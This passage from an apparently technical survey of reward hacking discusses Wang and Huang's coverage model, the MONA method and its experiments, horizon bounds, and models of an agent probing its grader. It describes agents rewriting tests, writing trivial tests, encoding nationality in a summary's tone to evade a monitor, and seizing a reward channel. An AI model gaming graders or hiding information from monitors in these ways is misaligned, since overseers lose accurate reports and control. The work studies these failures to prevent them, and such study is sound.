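where $r_i$ is the weight in the evaluation and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove in their Proposition 1 that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the designer would want, and puts in less whenever both amounts are above zero. The total value of the work is lower as a result.

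The proof compares marginal returns. The best division of effort makes $w_i g_i'(e_i)$ equal across dimensions, while the agent makes $\tilde{w}_i g_i'(e_i)$ equal. The ratio $\tilde{w}_i / w_i$ is lowest for the uncovered dimensions. If the agent put more effort into one of these than the best division does, equalising its marginal returns would require it to do the same in every other dimension, which would exceed its budget.

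For example, suppose that working code and secure code matter equally, but the evaluation covers only whether the code works. Let $r_i = w_i = 1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $g_i(e) = \sqrt{e}$. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5. With this $g_i$, effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so the agent spends 80% of its effort on making the code work and 20% on security. The work is worth about 5% less than if the agent had split its effort equally.

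In their Proposition 2, the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools, so coverage tends to zero unless the evaluation budget grows as fast. Suppose half of all tool pairs interact and developers write three checks per tool. With 10 tools there are $10 + 0.5 \times 45 = 32.5$ dimensions and 30 checks, or about 92% coverage. With 40 tools there are $40 + 0.5 \times 780 = 430$ dimensions and 120 checks, or about 28%. Keeping coverage at 92% would take nearly 400 checks, about ten per tool.

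### Problems with the argument from tools

Wang and Huang say they prove, rather than assume, that the problem worsens as tools are added, but they assume the growth in dimensions as their fifth axiom. The result changes if each tool interacts with only a few others. For example, if each tool interacts with five others, there are at most $3.5$ dimensions per tool, and three checks per tool cover about 86% of the dimensions, however many tools there are.

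It is also unclear what counts as coverage. Wang and Huang consider the objection that one overall score could cover every interaction, and reply that a single number covers only one dimension. But if that number were the designer's true value, $\sum_i w_i q_i$ with $q_i = g_i(e_i)$, an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. Coverage therefore depends on which qualities affect the score, not on how many numbers the evaluator reports.

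A more serious gap is in Proposition 2(c), which states that with enough tools the distortion exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. The proof cites Proposition 1 for the claim that distortion rises as coverage falls, but Proposition 1 shows only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete.

The claim fails in an extension of the example above. Suppose there are 12 equally important dimensions, with the same $r_i$, $\eta$ and $g_i$. The loss is 1.0% of the best possible value when the evaluation covers 11 dimensions, 5.7% when it covers four, 3.1% when it covers one, and zero when it covers none. The agent in this model partly shares the designer's values, and the evaluation distorts its effort by drawing it towards the covered dimensions. This distortion is small when very few dimensions are covered. If the evaluation were the agent's only motive, the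 loss in this example would rise steadily as coverage fell, but the model rules this out by requiring $\eta$ to be below 1.

Under the same assumptions, the loss in the tool example is 0.9% with 10 tools, 5.6% with 40 and 3.9% with 100. The absolute loss keeps rising, because more dimensions mean more value to lose, but it levels off. Wang and Huang's claim that hacking grows more severe without bound therefore doesn't follow from their axioms.

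The model also covers only one period. The agent divides its effort once, so it can't discover partway through a task that a check is missing. Wang and Huang leave a version with several periods to future work. They report no experiments, but they propose a test that gives the same AI model more tools and measures whether its work gets worse on the aspects that nobody evaluates.

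## The view that the optimisation horizon decides which exploits are learned

A grader's blind spots determine which exploits would earn reward. Whether an agent learns an exploit with several steps also depends on how training distributes reward across those steps. In the repair task, training reinforces the build that unlocks the test file only because the update credits that build with a pass many steps later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can therefore prevent such exploits by shortening the optimisation horizon, even if nobody can tell that the behaviour is bad.

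### Single-step and multi-step hacks

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step hacks, in which one undesired action receives a high reward, from multi-step hacks, in which the high return requires at least two steps together. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to.

Writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers is a single-step hack, because it needs no preparation. But whether a hack is single-step depends on what the agent can do in one step. If the agent can run the build, rewrite the tests and submit in one shell command, that exploit also takes a single step, and a shorter horizon does not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

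### How a set-up step earns credit

Suppose the build is optional and doesn't affect the repair. An agent that skips the build passes 60% of the time. An agent that runs it can write to the test file. Early in training, it rewrites the tests after 10% of builds, so it passes in $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 64\%$ of episodes with a build. Running the build raises the average score by 0.04, so training makes builds slightly more common. Training also makes rewriting more common after a build, which increases the build's effect on the score. Once the agent always rewrites the tests after a build, running the build raises the average score by 0.4.

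This can happen without the update singling out the build as important, because with a single score per episode, every step gets the same weight. *ProAS* (2026) shows this for GRPO, a widely used method whose baseline is the average score of several attempts at the same task, provided the attempts come from the current policy. The build at step 20 gets as much credit as the rewriting at step 39. Useless steps in a successful attempt get this credit too, but they are just as common in failed attempts, so their gains and losses cancel over many attempts.

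This averaging takes a lot of data. *From Reasoning to Agentic* estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail score, the signal-to-noise ratio for a single action is roughly 100 times worse than in a one-turn task. Intermediate rewards add more noise. *MJ* (2026) points out that a whole-episode total also credits an action with rewards the agent earned before taking it. If an agent earns a reward for a partial fix at step 10, a pointless command at step 20 gets credit for it. An agent can therefore learn a long exploit from a whole-episode score, but it learns slowly.

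Discounting reduces the credit that early steps get for a later reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action 20 steps before the final score gets 82% of the credit, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it gets 12%. This discourages an exploit with a delayed reward only if some alternative is rewarded sooner. If the exploit and honest work are rewarded at the same step, discounting scales both by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. For example, at step 20, a certain pass at step 40 and a 60% chance of a pass at step 40 are discounted equally.

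Other methods train a second network to estimate $V(s)$, the reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. They credit each action with the change in this estimate,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

plus a weighted sum of the later changes, in which the $l$-th later change has weight $(\gamma\lambda)^l$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Let $\gamma = 1$, and suppose that the agent now always rewrites the tests when it can. The estimate is 0.6 before the build and 1 after it, so $\delta_t$ is $0 + 1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ for the build. For the rewriting it is zero, because the estimate already assumes that the agent will rewrite the tests. A good value estimate thus singles out the set-up step as the one that mattered. Better credit assignment helps an agent learn long honest plans, but it helps with long exploits for the same reason.

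Some developers instead give each step its own score, often from a process reward model, a network trained to rate intermediate steps. This doesn't shorten the horizon if training still adds up the later scores, because the build then gets its own score plus credit for the eventual pass. The table compares these methods, assuming the build is at step 20, the score arrives at step 40, and the agent always rewrites the tests once it can. It shows credit relative to the 0.6 that honest work earns.

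| How training assigns credit | Credit for the build |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole episode | 0.4 |
| Final score discounted with $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.33 |
| Final score discounted with $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.05 |
| Change in an accurate value estimate | 0.4, with nothing left for the rewriting |
| Per-step scores, with later scores added | The build's own score plus 0.4 |
| Per-step scores, each optimised alone | The build's own score |

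### Optimising each step alone

The method in the last row is the basis of MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that chooses, in each state $s$, the action

$$\arg\max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The second term is how later rewards reach earlier actions. Removing it gives a myopic agent, which chooses $\arg\max_a r(s,a)$. Such an agent has no reason to run a build in order to rewrite the tests later, but it has no reason to read the source code before fixing the bug either, because reading earns nothing at the time.

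MONA puts a forecast in place of the missing term. An overseer, which may be a person or a model, estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training then looks for

$$\arg\max_a \Big( r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \Big),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer. To implement this, Farquhar and colleagues let the agent complete an episode, cut the record into episodes of one step each, add the approval to each reward, and apply the usual training update. The approval agents of Uesato and colleagues also optimised one step at a time, but without a separate reward from the environment.

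Good forecasts can make up for the short horizon. Suppose the approval equals $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^{e}(s')]$, where $V^e$ is the value of following some expert policy. The agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. An agent that does this in every state performs at least as well as the expert, by a standard result on policy improvement, so it is optimal if the expert is.

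But these results concern performance on the environment's reward, which may be a faulty proxy. In the repair task, an overseer who forecast the test score exactly would assign a value of 1 to a writable test file, and so would approve the build for the wrong reason. An agent trained with MONA would then learn the same exploit as one trained in the ordinary way. MONA's protection depends on an overseer who forecasts progress towards a working program and sees no value in access to the tests.

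### The proof from the diagram

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show how MONA changes an agent's incentives. In their diagram, $s_i$ is the state that results from action $a_i$. Their Theorem 3.1 states that when an agent chooses $a_i$ under ordinary reinforcement learning, it has a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ to the end of the episode, while under MONA it has a control incentive only on $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$.

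The proof looks for directed paths from the action to a reward the agent is maximising, since the variables along such paths are the ones on which the diagram allows a control incentive. An ordinary agent at step $i$ is maximising every later reward as well as the current one, and for each later step $j$ there is a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

This path passes through every state from $s_i$ to $s_j$ and ends at $r_j$, so the agent has an incentive on all of them. A MONA agent is maximising only $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, and the relevant paths are

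$$a_i \to s_i \to r_i^I \qquad\qquad a_i \to s_i \to r_i^A.$$

The action $a_i$ still influences $s_{i+1}$ and everything after it. But no arrow leads from those later variables to $r_i^I$ or $r_i^A$, so controlling them can't raise the score for $a_i$.

In the repair task, this removes the agent's reason to run the build just to raise the test score. The agent still has a reason to influence the approval itself, for example by persuading the overseer that the build is harmless. The theorem also doesn't cover steps the agent takes for other reasons. If the build is a normal part of the repair, the overseer will approve of it, and the test file will become writable anyway. Preventing the exploit then depends on whether the overseer disapproves of rewriting the tests.

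### Writing tests, then code

The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the two experiments with language models, both methods received the same rewards at each step. Only the ordinary method passed rewards from later steps back to earlier ones, so these two comparisons isolate the effect of the horizon.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve short Python problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, which another copy of Gemini scored for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program and was scored on the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers trained on 649 problems and held back 500 for evaluation, with ten training runs per method. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement,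 they told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests and programs that did little more than pass them. When a problem asked for a list of numbers in sorted order, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Each test was correct, so the first step, writing tests, scored well. The agent's training score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent had lower training scores but did better on the good tests. For the sorting problem, it wrote a program that called Python's sorting function.

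The length penalty probably made this exploit more attractive. It took between 0.2 and 1 point off typical answers, while passing every test earned 1 point, so a very short program could raise the reward considerably by avoiding most of the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a shortcut that MONA wouldn't prevent, in which the agent hard-codes the expected answers in the second step.

### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

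In the other language-model experiment, Gemini summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it, using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1. The best possible average without using nationality was therefore $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

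Over five runs, the ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant, for whom the right answer was to reject, than for a Welsh one. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality in the application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed close to 0.4.

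The monitor had little to do with the hiding. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment therefore shows that a later reward can teach a model to hide information in its text, but it isn't good evidence that penalties cause this.

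They also tested whether the exploit needed both steps by having an untrained copy of Gemini make decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in training, the untrained copy did almost as well as the agent, because a negative tone made it reject applications too. Later, the agent's decisions became much more accurate than the copy's. Training first produced slanted summaries that would sway any reader, and only later a code that the agent itself could read best.

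### The camera and the length of the horizon

The language-model experiments had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues studied intermediate horizons in Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

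They computed the best policy for each optimisation horizon from one step up to the full 50. They took the approval from the value function of a policy that did the task as intended, and added varying amounts of random noise to it. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box and did not block the camera. It blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent often failed at short horizons and needed a longer one to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

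In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. This is the most direct support for the view, because it ties the safe horizon to the number of steps in the exploit. But a developer who doesn't know of the exploit can't know how many steps it takes, and would have to guess cautiously.

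A shorter horizon might prevent hacking only because the agent never tries the exploit. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as MONA took to teach the task from scratch, so the change in incentives was enough to remove the exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues also report a setting in which a longer horizon didn't produce the expected exploit, though they call the results inconclusive and blame the training set-up. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Under ordinary training over the whole series, the agents tried such schemes but settled on the same competitive bidding as under MONA.

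### When approval depends on outcomes

The proof requires that approval not depend on what happens later. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues deliberately broke this condition. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as the approval for that summary. Training still optimised one step at a time, but hacking returned. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy, without any training, used the applicant's nationality to decide.

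In the diagram, this adds a path from the action through a later decision to the approval. The agent now gains from steering the frozen copy, though it no longer gains from cooperating with its future self. The same would happen in the repair task if a developer rated the build by having a frozen agent finish the job and then running the tests. If that agent rewrites writable tests 10% of the time, the build gets a rating of 0.64 instead of 0.6.

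Some automatic methods score a step by the outcomes that follow it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes one such method, Math-Shepherd, which generates several continuations from each step of a mathematical solution and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. These labels are unsuitable as approval in MONA because they depend on outcomes.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe:

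1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves of steps that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues.
3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the result.
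6. The agent finishes the real task, and the overseer uses the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

The language-model experiments used the second. A prediction market can fail without simulation, because traders who notice the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward and have no reason to mention the cheating. Safer kinds of approval also tend to limit the agent to plans the overseer can follow.

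### A reproduction with learned approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) reproduced part of the gridworld work and replaced the exact approval with a learned one. In the original results, a neural network trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and exact approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath took these figures from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they confirm what the original training runs found but aren't an independent replication.

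For the learned approval, Heath trained one classifier to predict whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Training lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at almost everything has hardly any opportunity to hack. The classifiers were simple and may have been too weak to teach any behaviour well. Training a classifier to predict hacking also requires labelled examples of it, whereas the main attraction of MONA is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise hacking.

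### What a short horizon costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, both for this reason and because they thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

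A compromise is to count the rewards of the next $M$ steps, add a forecast at the end of that window and ignore all later rewards. Unlike discounting, this gives nearby rewards nearly full weight and distant ones none. But when $M$ is greater than 1, later rewards can still have an indirect effect, because they shape how the agent will act in the next few steps, and those actions affect the rewards inside the current window.

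Farquhar and colleagues show that a longer horizon does not always bring a higher return, so developers cannot assume that adjusting $M$ trades performance for safety. In their example, the agent chooses between two paths of three steps, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1, takes the first path and earns 91 in total. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and earns −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead compares 91 with −91 and takes the first path.

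For the same reason, a short horizon doesn't strictly rule out long exploits. If the first steps of an exploit happen to earn a high reward within the horizon, the agent takes them without planning the rest, and may later be close enough to the payoff to complete the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for exploits, but they can't prove that the accidents are rare.

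### A safe horizon for errors in the environment

The safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concerns errors in modelling the environment, such as differences between a training sandbox and the real server. The reward function is the same in both environments and takes values between 0 and 1.

Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, in the probability that the two environments give to any set of next states. Let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance, which is the size of inversion that the developer is willing to accept. An inversion larger than $\varepsilon$ means that one policy beats another by more than $\varepsilon$ in the first environment and loses to it by more than $\varepsilon$ in the second. The theorem states that no such inversion exists if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

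$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the square root is $\sqrt{400} = 20$, and the safe horizon is $(2 + 20)/2 = 11$. This corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

The proof starts from a bound by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Writing $h$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$, the value of any policy differs between the two environments by at most

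$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta} = \frac{h(h-1)\delta}{1 + (h-1)\delta}.$$

An inversion larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible only if $B > \varepsilon$, and solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the formula. For small errors, $B$ grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because the environments can diverge at any step and each divergence can affect all later rewards. With $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 1 at a horizon of 11 but almost 50 at 100.

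The guarantee is of limited use for an agent that gets a single score at the end. At a discount factor of 0.91, a score of 1 at step 40 is worth only about 0.02 at the start. Inversions larger than 1 are then impossible whatever the environments, but mainly because the developer has given the task's outcome almost no weight in training.

### The same argument for errors in the reward

A similar argument covers the case in which the environment is correct and the reward is wrong. Suppose the proxy $\hat{R}$ never differs from the true reward $R^*$ by more than $d$ in any state and for any action. Under any policy, the two returns then differ by at most

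$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J^*(\pi)| \;\le\; d + \gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound of Lobel and Parr reduces to the same expression when the transition probabilities are exact. Now suppose that there is an inversion larger than $e$, so that for some policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$\hat{J}(\pi') - \hat{J}(\pi) > e \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) - J^*(\pi') > e.$$

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging the terms gives

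$$\big[\hat{J}(\pi') - J^*(\pi')\big] + \big[J^*(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\big] > 2e.$$

Each bracket is at most $d/(1-\gamma)$, so $d/(1-\gamma)$ must be greater than $e$. Inversions larger than $e$ are therefore impossible as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{e}{d}.$$

With $e = 1$ and $d = 0.01$, the horizon can be as long as 100 for an error in the reward, compared with 11 for an equally large error in the environment. Reward errors only add up from step to step, whereas an error in the environment can also change where the agent goes next.

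No better bound of this kind is possible. Suppose one action has a true reward of $d$ and a proxy reward of 0, and another has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of $d$. A policy that always takes the first action beats one that always takes the second by $d/(1-\gamma)$ under the true reward, and loses by the same amount under the proxy.

However, $d$ is the largest error anywhere, including in states the agent rarely visits. Once an agent has rewritten the tests, the proxy can be 1 where the true reward is 0, so $d = 1$. The condition then requires the effective horizon to be no longer than $e$. But when rewards are between 0 and 1, no two returns can differ by more than the effective horizon anyway, so the theorem rules out nothing. Lobel and Parr note a similar limitation of their own bound, which allows two completely different reward functions when the reward error is 1.

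This error matters even if only one state in a million has it. The proxy's average error over all states would be very small, but training can produce a policy that goes to that state in every episode. $d$ can also equal 1 without tampering. When the grader gives only 0 or 1, a single broken program that passes the original tests is enough.

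## When it pays to probe the grader or wait for an opening

So far, the agent in the repair task has known how its grader works. Many agents have to find out first, or wait until an exploit becomes possible. The four views differ on whether probing and waiting need a separate model. On the first view they don't, because a policy that probes or waits has a proxy return and a true return like any other. The objection is that these returns depend on facts that the definition of a hackable pair leaves out, such as how likely the grader is to be weak, the penalty for checking, and how long the agent must wait. Some calculations with made-up numbers show how much these facts matter.

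### What a probe is worth

Suppose the agent can rewrite the test file but doesn't know which of two graders will score its work. A weak grader runs the test file as is. A strong grader compares the file with a saved copy and gives 0 if anything has changed. The agent assigns probability $p$ to the grader being weak, and honest work scores $h$ on average with either grader. The agent can probe the grader by adding a blank line to the test file, making an interim submission to see whether it is rejected, and then removing the line. Probing carries a penalty of $c$.

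Rewriting the tests without checking scores $p$ on average. An agent that probes can rewrite the tests if the grader is weak and repair the program honestly if it is strong, which scores

$$p + (1-p)h - c.$$

If $h$ is at least $p$, honest work is the best choice without a probe. Probing then adds $p(1-h) - c$, so it is worthwhile when $c < p(1-h)$. With $p = 0.2$, $h = 0.6$ and $c = 0.05$, the three policies compare as follows.

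| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the tests without checking | 0.2 | 0 |
| Repair honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probe, then choose | 0.63 | 0.48 |

The agent gains from probing because the expected benefit, $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$, exceeds the 0.05 deducted for the probe. The true return in the last row does not include this deduction, which would lower it to 0.43. A model in which the agent can only repair or rewrite predicts honest work, because repairing has an expected reward of 0.6 and rewriting only 0.2.

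Adding the third policy, which probes, also makes the rewards a hackable pair. Without it, the proxy and the true reward rank the other two policies in the same order, so the pair is unhackable. Existing theory therefore gives the right answer, provided that the set of policies includes probing. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues allows all randomised policies, so probing is always included, but for the same reason the pair counts as hackable however large the penalty for probing.

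Probing is worthwhile here only because a failed exploit gets the whole submission rejected. If the strong grader restored the original tests instead, the agent could attempt the repair and also rewrite the tests. It would score $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$ without a probe and would have no reason to probe.

### How the best policy changes

If $p > h$, rewriting the tests blindly earns more expected proxy reward than honest work, and probing first earns even more when $c < (1-p)h$. With $h = 0.6$ and $c = 0.05$, the best policy under the proxy changes twice as $p$ rises.

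| Chance that the grader is weak | Best policy under the proxy | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5% | Repair honestly | 0.6 |
| 12.5% to about 92% | Probe, then choose | $0.6(1-p)$ |
| Above about 92% | Rewrite without checking | 0 |

If a developer fixes weak graders one at a time, the true return therefore rises gradually until 12.5% of graders are weak. Below that share, the agent no longer gains expected reward by probing, and the true return jumps from 0.525 to 0.6. The agent's skill matters too, since with $p = 0.2$ it stops gaining from probing once honest work succeeds more than 75% of the time.

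An agent that faces $n$ tasks with the same grader needs to probe only once and can use the result on every task, so the condition becomes $c < np(1-h)$. Over ten tasks, a 1.25% chance of a weak grader justifies the probe, compared with 12.5% for a single task. The models that cheated at Wordle likewise tended to reuse a trick after finding it.

If every training task has the same weak grader, the agent doesn't need to probe it, because training reinforces the exploit directly. Probing within an episode earns extra reward when training mixes weak and strong graders that look alike at the start.

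### The value of information

The quantity $p(1-h)$ is an example of the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can do by learning something before deciding. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, follow Howard's 1966 work on this idea and define it for POMDPs. Let $U(A \mid B)$ be the expected return when the agent chooses its action using the information $A$, as judged with the information $B$. The value of some further information $T$ is

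$$\Lambda(T; A \mid B) = U(A \cup T \mid B) - U(A \mid B).$$

In the repair task, let $A$ and $B$ both be what the agent knows before the probe, and let $T$ be the probe's result. The agent can achieve an expected proxy return of 0.68 with the result and 0.6 without it, so the result is worth 0.08. Information can't lower the expected proxy return of an agent that chooses optimally, because the agent could ignore it. But it can lower the expected true return, because the agent chooses by the proxy. Under the true reward, the same result is worth $0.48 - 0.6 = -0.12$.

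Some facts are valuable only in combination. Suppose the agent needs to know both that the grader is weak and which of several test files it runs. Either fact alone might be worth nothing, even though the two together are worth 0.08. Strauss and colleagues propose crediting both observations in such cases, by comparing the value of a decision when an observation is in the recorded history with its value when that observation is masked.

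Standard POMDP theory can therefore describe an agent that learns about its grader. The designer has to put the possible graders in the hidden state and include both the agent's beliefs about them and the actions that reveal which one is in use. Leaving out any of these can produce a wrong prediction, as in the model whose only actions were repairing and rewriting.

### Agents that experiment with their reward

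Researchers have argued in general terms that a sufficiently capable agent would want to test what determines its reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that keeps several models of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. An operator types in its rewards. In one model the reward is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard, and in another it is how satisfied the operator is. Both fit the agent's past experience, but under the first the best plan is to take over the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from experimenting with its reward channel to learn which model is right, and could then adjust its strategy.

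Cohen and Hutter propose a pessimistic agent instead. It adds models in order of probability until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return among them. With a threshold of 95% in the probing example, the agent must consider both graders. Honest work scores 0.6 with either grader, while probing scores 0.95 if the grader is weak and only 0.55 if it is strong. Honest work has the better worst case, so the agent doesn't probe. But pessimism doesn't protect a grader that the agent is confident it can fool. If the agent is already 99% sure that the grader is weak, it ignores the possibility of a strong one and rewrites the tests.

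They also prove a more general result about events that have never happened before, such as the agent editing a test file. Let $w_E$ be the prior probability of a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

If the agent considers the zero-reward model, its worst-case return from causing the event is zero. It then either prefers another action or defers to a mentor, such as a human whose behaviour the designers trust. If $w_E$ is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a threshold of 99.999%. The guarantee ends once the event has happened, even if a mentor caused it by editing the tests for a good reason. Cohen and Hutter's agent is also too demanding to compute unless its set of models is very simple, and they describe their argument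 about reward experiments as informal and unsettled.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that if designers send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward. No observation can refute this. In an article in The Decoder, two of the three describe a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and an agent that receives this number through a camera. In the past, the agent's rewards have matched both the display and the camera image. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which gives it a reason to control what the camera records from then on.

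The article says that a rational agent should run this test if doing so risks little reward, which is the same condition as in the probing calculation. The condition is easy to meet when many steps remain. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.001, earns 0.6 per step honestly and has 1,000 steps left, the test has an expected gain of $1000 \times 0.001 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. The agent should therefore be willing to give up to two thirds of one step's honest reward to run it.

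### Whether training teaches an agent to probe

These arguments concern agents that plan to get reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward. A note added in September 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

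The probing calculation can be useful whichever side is right. REINFORCE makes probing more common if episodes with a probe score higher on average, whether or not the agent has any desire for reward. What changes is that the agent must already make good use of the answer. Suppose that early in training, when a probe reveals a weak grader, the agent rewrites the tests in a fraction $x$ of cases and otherwise repairs the program. An episode with a probe then scores

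$$h + p\,x\,(1-h) - c.$$

With the earlier numbers and $x = 0.1$, this is 0.558, which is less than the 0.6 from honest work. Training therefore discourages probing until the agent has learned to use the result. Probing raises the score only when $x$ exceeds $0.05/0.08$, or 62.5%. An agent that maximised reward by planning would not have this problem, because it would work out in advance how to use the result.

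Strauss and colleagues describe a related difficulty in learning to gather any kind of information. The benefit may arrive hundreds of steps after the observation, and an exploring agent may seldom encounter both the information and the decision that needs it. They cite evidence that transformer agents fail on long tasks when they must first act to observe a cue. Strauss and colleagues have not yet tested their own method of crediting earlier observations for later benefits.

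The barrier disappears if probing doesn't reduce the score, because any $x$ above zero then raises it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies agents in this position. They can come across a parser, a metadata file or a benchmark script through normal exploration of the task, and their instructions don't mention evaluation or oversight. An agent that has to read the directory anyway may learn how the grader works without taking any extra steps. Penalizing deliberate probes, such as interim submissions, doesn't prevent this kind of discovery.

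### Preparing for an exploit that opens later

An agent may know about an exploit but need time to make it possible. Suppose it earns $r$ per step for honest work. Alternatively, it can spend $k$ steps without reward to gain access to the grader, and then earn 1 per step by tampering. If the task continues indefinitely and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the two plans are worth

$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

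Tampering is the better choice when $\gamma^k > r$. With $k = 0$, this holds for any $r$ below 1, which matches the wireheading lemma of Africa and Ting. For larger $k$, whether tampering is better depends heavily on the discount factor $\gamma$.

The preparation might also fail. If it works with probability $s$, and the agent otherwise returns to honest work after $k$ steps, the condition becomes $\gamma^k\big(s + (1-s)r\big) > r$. The table shows the longest preparation that meets this condition when $r = 0.6$.

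| Discount factor | Preparation always works | Preparation works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.95 | 9 steps | 5 steps |
| 0.99 | 50 steps | 28 steps |

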